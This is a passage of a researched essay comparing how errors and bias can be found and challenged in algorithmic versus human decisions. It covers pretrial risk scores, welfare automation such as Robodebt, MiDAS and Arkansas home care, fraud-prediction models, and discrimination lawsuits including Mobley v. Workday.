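The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence.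 A single policy on overrides would therefore either permit harmful overrides by the weaker judges or prevent useful ones by the best.

The most direct test of how a score affects court decisions came from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a randomly chosen half of hearings included the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age, current charge and criminal history, along with a recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the county's court commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. For people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners allowed release without any payment in 45% of cases when they had the score and 58% when they didn't.

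Outcomes did not improve. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suspect that the score ranked risk poorly in Dane County and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently because of the bail decision.

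This doesn't refute the simulated gains in New York, because the county used a simpler tool and left the final decision to people. But it does show how little we can predict about a real courtroom from a simulation. Dane County did not wait for the results before deciding to provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

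### Does a recorded recommendation expose the judge?

When a system's recommendations are on file, an investigator can look at the people it recommended releasing and see which of them the judge jailed anyway. Suppose he jailed 30% of the Black defendants in this group and 20% of the white ones. She would need about 300 cases of each race from the group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. The New York judges averaged about 2,200 cases each over five years, so it may be possible to test one judge this way. Testing one recruiter with fictitious applicants could take decades.

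But a gap in overrides does not prove bias. If the score underestimates risk in one group, a judge who notices and corrects for it will appear to discriminate. The judge may also have learned something in the hearing that the score left out, as the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done. A short written reason for each override would help, though the judge might make it up afterwards. Even a pattern that strongly suggested bias would rarely lead to damages, because judges are largely immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

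The record is least useful when the judge always follows the score's recommendation, because the investigator cannot tell whether he considered each defendant and agreed, or stopped looking at the files.

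## Did automating welfare benefits make wrongful decisions easier to find?

A welfare agency normally has to tell people when it refuses or cuts a benefit, and they can appeal. Rejected job applicants rarely get either a notice or an appeal. Wrongful decisions may therefore be easier to find in benefits than in hiring, whether people or software made them.

### What agencies learn about their own staff

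When the US Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, they can appeal to one of the agency's administrative law judges. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of winning could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. If one judge would grant 30 of a hundred claims and another would grant 76 of the same hundred, at least 46 claims would get the wrong answer from one of them, but the rates would not show which claims those were or which judge was wrong about each.

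People may not act even when the figures are extreme. A judge in Huntington, West Virginia, granted 1,280 of the 1,284 cases he decided in the 2010 fiscal year. A lawyer had been paying him for favourable decisions since 2004, and employees in his office had complained to their managers, but he stayed on the bench until a newspaper published his numbers in 2011.

Social Security also checks samples of decisions, but it looks harder for undeserved approvals than for undeserved refusals. By law it must review at least half of the disability approvals that state offices make before paying benefits, and there is no such quota for refusals. A wrongful refusal is mostly reexamined only if the claimant appeals, so a caseworker's mistake about someone who doesn't appeal may last for the rest of that person's life. Federal courts send back nearly half of the refusals that reach them, but few claimants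 get that far, and those who do probably have stronger cases. Nobody can therefore work out from the courts' figures how many of the other refusals were wrong.

### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government demanded repayment of benefits from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. The law required officials to look at what a person actually earned each fortnight. The program instead averaged tax office income figures over a longer period and compared the result with what the person had reported. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government treated anyone who could not explain a mismatch as owing it money.

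Suppose a cleaner earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program then treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, so she seems to have been overpaid. For someone with steady pay all year, averaging would give the right answer.

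The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by keeping their tax refunds and taking money from their bank accounts. Some of them did owe money, since the final settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as much as the government had collected.

Officials had been warned before the scheme began, according to the findings of a royal commission quoted in the Federal Court's judgment. The commission, a public inquiry that ran from 2022 to 2023, found that the social services department's own lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that a minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and it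 falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

Outsiders noticed the fault fairly quickly too. A tribunal rejected averaging in many individual appeals, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely on averaged income for almost three more years, stopping in November 2019, the month a class action began.

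That lawsuit led the government to repay the A$751 million, plus A$112 million that The Conversation describes as interest. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office. Such a claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew or did not care that people would suffer. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2026.

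Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death and that death made them mentally ill. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

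### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, and also accused claimants of fraud. MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency had supplied. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage figures did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS treated her as having deliberately misled the agency.

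Replying did not always help, because certain multiple-choice answers produced a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also said she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not assess intent. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming in June 2013, and nearly a year later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and in May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

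Consultants had advised the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to spread earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures. In one group of cases that the agency later reversed, 72% had involved averaged quarterly wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants, and the consultants wanted to change that culture. The hesitation had probably protected many innocent people. But the consultants also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, and the agency instead let the system decide some cases alone.

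The state's later review allows a rough comparison between the system and the staff. Michigan Public (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The system alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M* puts total reversals at about 44,000, which implies that reviewers also reversed roughly 44% of the findings in which staff had taken part. The second figure is a poor measure of independent human judgment, because staff followed the same logic trees. Accounts of MiDAS often cite a higher figure, 93%, which is the share the agency overturned in an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, as FOX 17 reported in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

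A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had reported everything correctly. Kristen Mendyk, another of the people who sued, accepted that she had given a wrong wage figure but said it was a mistake. An agency witness said that a human examiner had found her guilty of fraud. But in the computer's log, the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, appeared beside the steps that decided and closed her case. Those steps took several seconds and ran sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The log gave the judge a clearer reason to doubt the witness than a caseworker's paper file probably would have.

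MiDAS started in October 2013, and by April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In August 2015 the agency took 8,500 cases back from the hearing system, and its staff upheld the fraud finding in about 8% of the first 7,328 they reviewed, FOX 17 (2015) reported. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions the same month.

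According to a later opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director acted after her staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. One of her senior officials, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear from the record when he gave it or which director ignored him. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic decisions had broken federal rules.

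Refunds came fairly soon after that. In 2017 the agency was returning more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund while the appeal was pending. It later accepted that he owed nothing. He and others sued, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people in their position could claim damages from the state.

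Michigan agreed to pay about 3,000 people a total of $20 million to settle the case over MiDAS, its Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system (Carr, 2024). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. Many other people the state had wrongly accused could not claim a share because eligibility depended on when the agency had first taken their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

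### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people keep living at home. Nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care to provide. From 2016 they still asked more than 280 questions, but a computer program decided the hours, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which fought the change in court. The program sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the care scheme, about 4,000, had lost hours.

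One of them was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that his care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. He and his family began to consider a nursing home.

A cut in hours was not necessarily an error. The state argued that the nurses had been arbitrary, and some people gained hours. How much care each group should get was partly a political choice, though the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours. But the software also contained clear errors. The company that installed it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly and used a version that left out diabetes problems, which affected about 19% of beneficiaries. Advocates discovered these errors only during the litigation, The Markup (2020)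 reported.

The first error came to light in a federal courtroom in 2016. Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, asked the algorithm's designer to work out by hand which group one of De Liban's clients belonged in. The designer's answer differed from the software's, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. In principle, anyone in the department could have done the same check, but senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it.

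Ordinary appeals had exposed very little. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. Others thought the state should compensate those people.

Legal Aid won the federal case because the state had not explained the cuts properly. The state rewrote its notices and kept using the program. In May 2018 a state judge ordered the state to stop because it had not properly adopted the rule behind the program, and a week later he asked why he should not hold the department in contempt for continuing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment either, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid said it would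 not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the same newspaper's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued again, reports that the state's next tool classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle the case, including $120,000 to each of three plaintiffs (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). The payment was unusual because a state's legal immunity normally limits people on Medicaid who sue it to a change in its practices, with no money for the care they missed.

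### Why readable rules did not help sooner

All three systems ran on rules that someone could read, but the rerun test would have missed the errors in Robodebt and MiDAS because they did not depend on a claimant's race or sex. Inspection worked for Robodebt in a sense, since the lawyers in Canberra had compared its rule with the statute in 2014, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on what they found.

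In Arkansas, reading the published algorithm would have misled people because the software was running something else. Kroll and colleagues had pointed out this danger. People discovered the difference only by working through a case and questioning the designer on the witness stand.

Robodebt and MiDAS also treated a claimant's failure to respond as confirmation. If a claimant had moved house or stopped checking an old account, the agency recorded a debt that nobody disputed. Undisputed debts look like success to the agency, and the Australian government expected Robodebt and related measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Admitting the error would have meant giving up those savings as well as refunding the money.

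Those who did object often lacked the facts they needed. In MiDAS's notices, the agency told people that they had misled it but not why it thought they had done so on purpose. In Idaho, which also used a formula to set disabled people's care budgets, the agency did not let them see the whole assessment form or its results. According to Brown and colleagues, a judge there found that the state had built the formula on a small, unrepresentative data set and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs.

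Finding the fault may still depend on getting a lawyer. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes a disabled woman in Michigan whose Medicaid application the state denied after she lost her private insurance. Her lawyer said an IT error caused the denial.

### Models that predict fraud

Some European agencies use machine-learning models to choose whose claims to investigate, but let officials decide whether a claimant owes money. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam ranked people on welfare with a model that used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' remarks on their appearance. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and ran it on profiles they could alter one detail at a time. In 2023, they reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the risk score.

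So the rerun test worked on a model made of hundreds of decision trees, which nobody could usefully have read. It came too late to help anyone on the list, because the city had already stopped using the model after its own auditors criticized it. The selective labels problem also meant that the journalists could not tell how much fraud the model would have missed, since it had learned from past investigations, only some of which officials had chosen at random.

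Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications. The model had only 15 inputs, left out nationality and sex, and was of a type that people can inspect. The city checked how often it wrongly flagged applicants from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted past cases in the training data until the gap had nearly disappeared. When the city tried the adjusted model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

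Smart Check failed, but it compares well with the other systems here as a way of finding faults. The city decided beforehand what to measure, and it compared the model with its own staff. Within months, it learned that a correction that had worked on old data did not work on new applicants.

Other governments have been less open about their models. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions examined a model that picks out suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and found unequal results by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of these findings in December 2024 through a freedom of information request. In France, campaigners obtained the code of older models that scored families on benefits, and found that a low income could itself raise the risk score. They and other groups took the family benefits agency to the country's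 highest administrative court in October 2024.

Journalists in Sweden had better evidence for their 2024 study of benefit claims by parents who stayed home with a sick child. The social insurance agency had checked some claims at random as well as those its model selected. Using the random checks as a baseline, the journalists estimated how often the model flagged honest claimants from different groups, and found higher rates for women and people with foreign backgrounds.

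### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which childcare-benefit claims its staff should check. One input was whether the parent had Dutch nationality, and officials received high-scoring claims with no explanation of the score. People often describe the childcare-benefits scandal as the work of this algorithm, but if these had been the only problems, many foreign parents would have faced an unfair check and kept their money.

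The parents were ruined mainly by how officials and judges interpreted the law. A parent who could not document a contribution of a few hundred euros might have to repay the whole year's childcare benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion of organised fraud. Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. An internal legal adviser had recommended compensation for one group of families in 2017, but her superiors ignored the advice.

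A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each in compensation. An audit of the model could have found that it used nationality as an input. Removing that input would have spread the investigations more fairly, but it would not have protected Dutch-born parents with missing receipts.

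### One error and many victims

A uniform error should be easier to notice than many different ones, since appeals against twenty different caseworkers might show no pattern. Suppose that one in a hundred people with a wrongful debt appeals, and that a tribunal recognises a pattern after 20 similar appeals. By then about 2,000 people have received wrongful debts, whether from a program or from a caseworker who repeats the same mistake. A caseworker who makes that mistake on forty claims a week would take about a year to reach that number, while a program that wrongs 8,300 people a month, which was Robodebt's average, would take about a week.

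Appeals take time, and the program wrongs more people than the caseworker during the delay. If the first ruling comes six months after the pattern could have appeared, the program has wronged another 50,000 people and the caseworker about 1,000. Governments can also continue a scheme after they know it is unlawful. The judge who approved the Robodebt settlement thought the scheme's unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, about two and a half years before the scheme ended. At its average pace, the government would have raised debts against roughly 250,000 more people in that time.

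An examiner with five claimants' payslips and a telephone could have found the problem with MiDAS in a day or two, before the agency sent any demands. Of the fraud findings that MiDAS made by itself and nobody appealed, 85% were wrong. At that error rate, the chance that five findings picked at random are all correct is about 1 in 13,000.

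## Is discrimination easier to prove in court against a model than against a person?

A claimant whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud could clear herself with payslips, but a job applicant who suspects discrimination rarely has such simple evidence. She has to prove either disparate treatment or disparate impact. American judges settled how to apply these theories to people long before anyone sued over a model, and their rules give a lot of protection to decision-makers who use discretion.

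### How discretion protects people

A Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. Defendants received death sentences in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. After adjustment for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld his sentence, five to four. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had a discriminatory purpose, and he could not prove that with statewide figures. Justice Powell wrote that criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court would demand "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

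It is hard to see where McCleskey could have found such proof. Powell noted that lawyers cannot call jurors to explain their verdict, and he thought it improper to make prosecutors defend old decisions to seek the death penalty. Other officials have similar protection. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set maximum fees at the Kansas City stockyards, including how much of the record he had read. The Supreme Court said they should never have done so, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's. Courts make an exception when there is strong evidence of bad faith, but a claimant usually has to rely on what the official wrote down. Private recruiters lack this protection, so a lawyer can question one under oath, though his answers may be unreliable.

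Plaintiffs don't have to prove motive under disparate-impact law, which has covered human judgment as well as tests since *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions and lost each to a white colleague. The bank had no precise criteria and relied on its supervisors' opinions. The Supreme Court held that she could challenge this reliance as a practice with a disparate impact, since an employer could otherwise escape the law by adding an interview to a biased test. A plaintiff must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. When supervisors rely on their own opinions, there may be no more specific practice to identify. Since 1991 the employment statute has let plaintiffs challenge a whole decision process if they cannot separate its parts.

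Bringing enough people together in one lawsuit is harder. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees over pay and promotion, which the company left largely to local managers. The majority refused to let them sue as one class. Justice Scalia wrote that leaving such decisions to managers was "a policy against having uniform employment practices", and that the women therefore had no common practice to challenge.

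That ruling matters because it can limit the sample size. If one store manager promotes 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the difference could easily be chance. If 100 stores had the same figures, the combined difference would be about nine standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. But after *Dukes*, the women cannot easily combine the stores' figures unless they find something the managers shared, and a manager who decides a few promotions a year may never make enough decisions to rule out chance.

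People sometimes reveal a discriminatory motive in writing, which a model will not do. When the accounting firm Price Waterhouse refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, one of the partners who assessed her wrote that she needed "a course at charm school". Such remarks, which suggested a dislike of assertive women, became central to her Supreme Court case in 1989.

### Suing the company that made the software

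Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a human-resources technology company, and every employer turned him down. One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

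Workday argued that employment discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

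At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about this. So unless the law also covered the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person rejecting CVs by hand. But the vendor would not be an agent if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen, as a spreadsheet can.

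According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in the same order but let his disparate-impact claims continue. A hundred rejections from unconnected recruiters would have proved little about any one recruiter, but Workday's software had allegedly screened every one of Mobley's applications. Lin thought the number and timing of the rejections, along with the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, made the claim plausible. At that stage, she had to assume his allegations were true.

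In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It covers people aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened after September 2020 but did not recommend. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the AI system as a "unified policy", which the women at Walmart had lacked. Lin quoted *Dukes*, where the Supreme Court had said that a biased test could unite the claims of every applicant who took it. The members did not have to show that they were qualified for each job, because they were asking, among other things, for a chance to compete on equal terms.

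This is the clearest legal advantage of a shared model over scattered human judgment, but Lin applied a lenient test that requires little more than a plausible allegation. Workday objected that employers can switch off its AI features and that the effects may vary between employers. Lin deferred those points until a later stage, when Workday can ask her to break up the collective. The only immediate result was that potential members would receive a notice. There may be a great many, since by Workday's count employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period.

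The size of the case has also burdened Mobley's lawyers. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had issued no subpoenas by mid-January. Lin cancelled the deadline for their motion to certify a class, which was two days away.

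The age claim depends on a legal question unrelated to software. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had already taken that view. Lin's order of 6 March let the applicants continue, though Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed very little. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday appeal on this point immediately. A higher court could still end the age claim without anyone examining how the model treats older people.

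### Who gets to see the bias tests?

A model should be easier to examine than a person during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. Mobley and the other plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results of Workday's own bias tests. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request, finding that attorney-client privilege protected all three. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

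The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers what people tell their lawyers and not the underlying facts, and that code written by data scientists is not legal advice. They also pointed out that Workday had advertised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, Beeler answered the first point by saying that raw data are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them may reveal the lawyer's thinking. She also held that Workday had not given up the privilege merely by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit. Lin upheld the decision on 24 June.

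Favro, in *AI Governance*, notes that Beeler found the tests had "probative value", even if they were not the best evidence of disparate impact. Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself in court. Outside court, it told Reuters in June 2026 that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The people suing cannot check that claim against the test results.

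The plaintiffs could run their own tests if they had the applicants' records, but Beeler also ruled that Workday did not control its customers' data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes that ruling almost entirely to the wording of Workday's contracts, under which each employer owns its content. Workday may disclose the data under a court order but has no right to demand them from customers at will. Employers can still receive subpoenas, but Maatman and colleagues report that some that did told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.

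A tester who has the applications still needs to know who belongs to which group. The plaintiffs had asked for that information about the data Workday used to evaluate its models for bias. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order from the previous May, Beeler accepted Workday's statement that "no such data exists". Lin has suggested using graduation dates to estimate age, but disability is harder to estimate.

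The plaintiffs won access to Workday's federal reports on its own workforce because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The reports could show what Workday knew about disparities, but they are a poor substitute for scores from the employers that rejected Mobley.

A recruiter isn't necessarily easier to investigate, since he has no code to disclose and probably never tested himself for bias. But a plaintiff can make him answer questions. With a model, she may need the vendor's software, records from hundreds of employers and an expert to analyze them together, and the vendor's lawyers can withhold the evidence that would be easiest to use.

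The case expanded again on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The law may therefore protect applicants who live and apply outside California. Workday's liability would depend on its own conduct, not on whether its customers had broken the law. Lin also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave and similar gaps as signs of illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

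Workday denies all the claims, and by summer 2026 no court had decided whether any were true. The plaintiffs had yet to prove that its software rejects older, Black or disabled applicants at a higher rate, or that any such gap comes from the AI rather than employers' settings. If they prove both, Workday can still try to show that its tools measure what the jobs require.

### Secret scores and other ways to sue

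*Louis v. SafeRent* was settled before a verdict. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a long record of paying rent on time, was turned down for a flat in Massachusetts after the tenant-screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She had a government voucher that would have paid most of the rent. She and others alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, and therefore had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent said landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to proceed. The company settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body validated the score.

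The plaintiffs in SafeRent did not have to reconstruct the tenant-screening score's formula before arguing that it left out the value of housing vouchers. Landlords who refuse voucher holders on instinct might also be ignoring that value, but the plaintiffs would have had to find and sue each landlord.

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid having to prove discrimination. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software rates how well candidates match a job. They argue that its ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that gives people the right to see certain reports about them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the applicants win, their position would be closer to that of a person refused a loan, who at least knows there is a file to ask about. The act would still not cover a recruiter's private impression of a candidate.

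People have also used the constitutional right to due process, which requires government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or certain other interests. Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison in Wisconsin after COMPAS rated him high-risk, and he argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's highest court rejected this argument because Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and because the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court did require written warnings about the tool's secrecy and limits, and said judges must not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

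Teachers in Houston had more success challenging the scores their school district used as grounds for dismissal. A company called SAS produced the scores by estimating how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The formula was a trade secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check the results. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge threw out the teachers' other claims but held that their due-process claim could go to trial. Without the company's information, he wrote, the scores would remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

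The two scores were about equally secret, but the Wisconsin judge could say he had reached the sentence on his own, whereas the Houston district treated a bad score as a reason to dismiss someone. A score may therefore be harder to challenge when a person with discretion makes the final decision, even if that person nearly always goes along with the score.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

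The EEOC supported Mobley in court in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). But in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

In December 2025 the Justice Department became the first department to remove disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* quotes the department's reason, that recipients should be judged on "their actual conduct, not on statistical outcomes" or circumstances they cannot control. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) lists four departments that had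 followed by July: Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor. Since 2001 the Supreme Court has barred private individuals from suing to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and a person disadvantaged by a federally funded benefits program cannot sue in their place.

Employment is different because in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the act that covers jobs. In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Justice Department attacked how the EEOC applies it. According to HR Law Watch, the department argues that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, which raises constitutional problems. In the department's view, disparate impact is acceptable only as a way to uncover intentional discrimination. A group of former EEOC officials has publicly disagreed.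 The opinion does not bind courts or amend the statute.

The concern about pressure has some basis for models too. When Relman Colfax searched for a fairer version of Upstart's lending model, it compared candidate models partly by their results for each racial group. None of these models used an applicant's race, and nobody got a lower score for being white, but someone who thinks the law should ignore race will still object to choosing a model this way. The search was more like replacing a needlessly exclusive test than imposing a quota, and without it the lender would have kept whatever disparity the original training happened to produce.

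The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, and to stop collecting annual workforce reports. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency wants to end the reports because Title VII permits but does not require them, and because they take employers an estimated 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow comparison of selection rates by race and sex. Withdrawing the guidelines could hurt employers too, because they would still have to justify a test with a disparate impact but would lose an officially approved method for doing so. Losing the records would hurt an applicant more, because she could not calculate an impact ratio without them. The workforce reports are also among the few things that Mobley's side has managed to obtain.

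The law has changed most in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amended Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The previous version had endorsed the "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. The Bureau's main reason is that the act's wording does not support disparate-impact claims, and it gives the wording more weight than reliance on the old interpretation.

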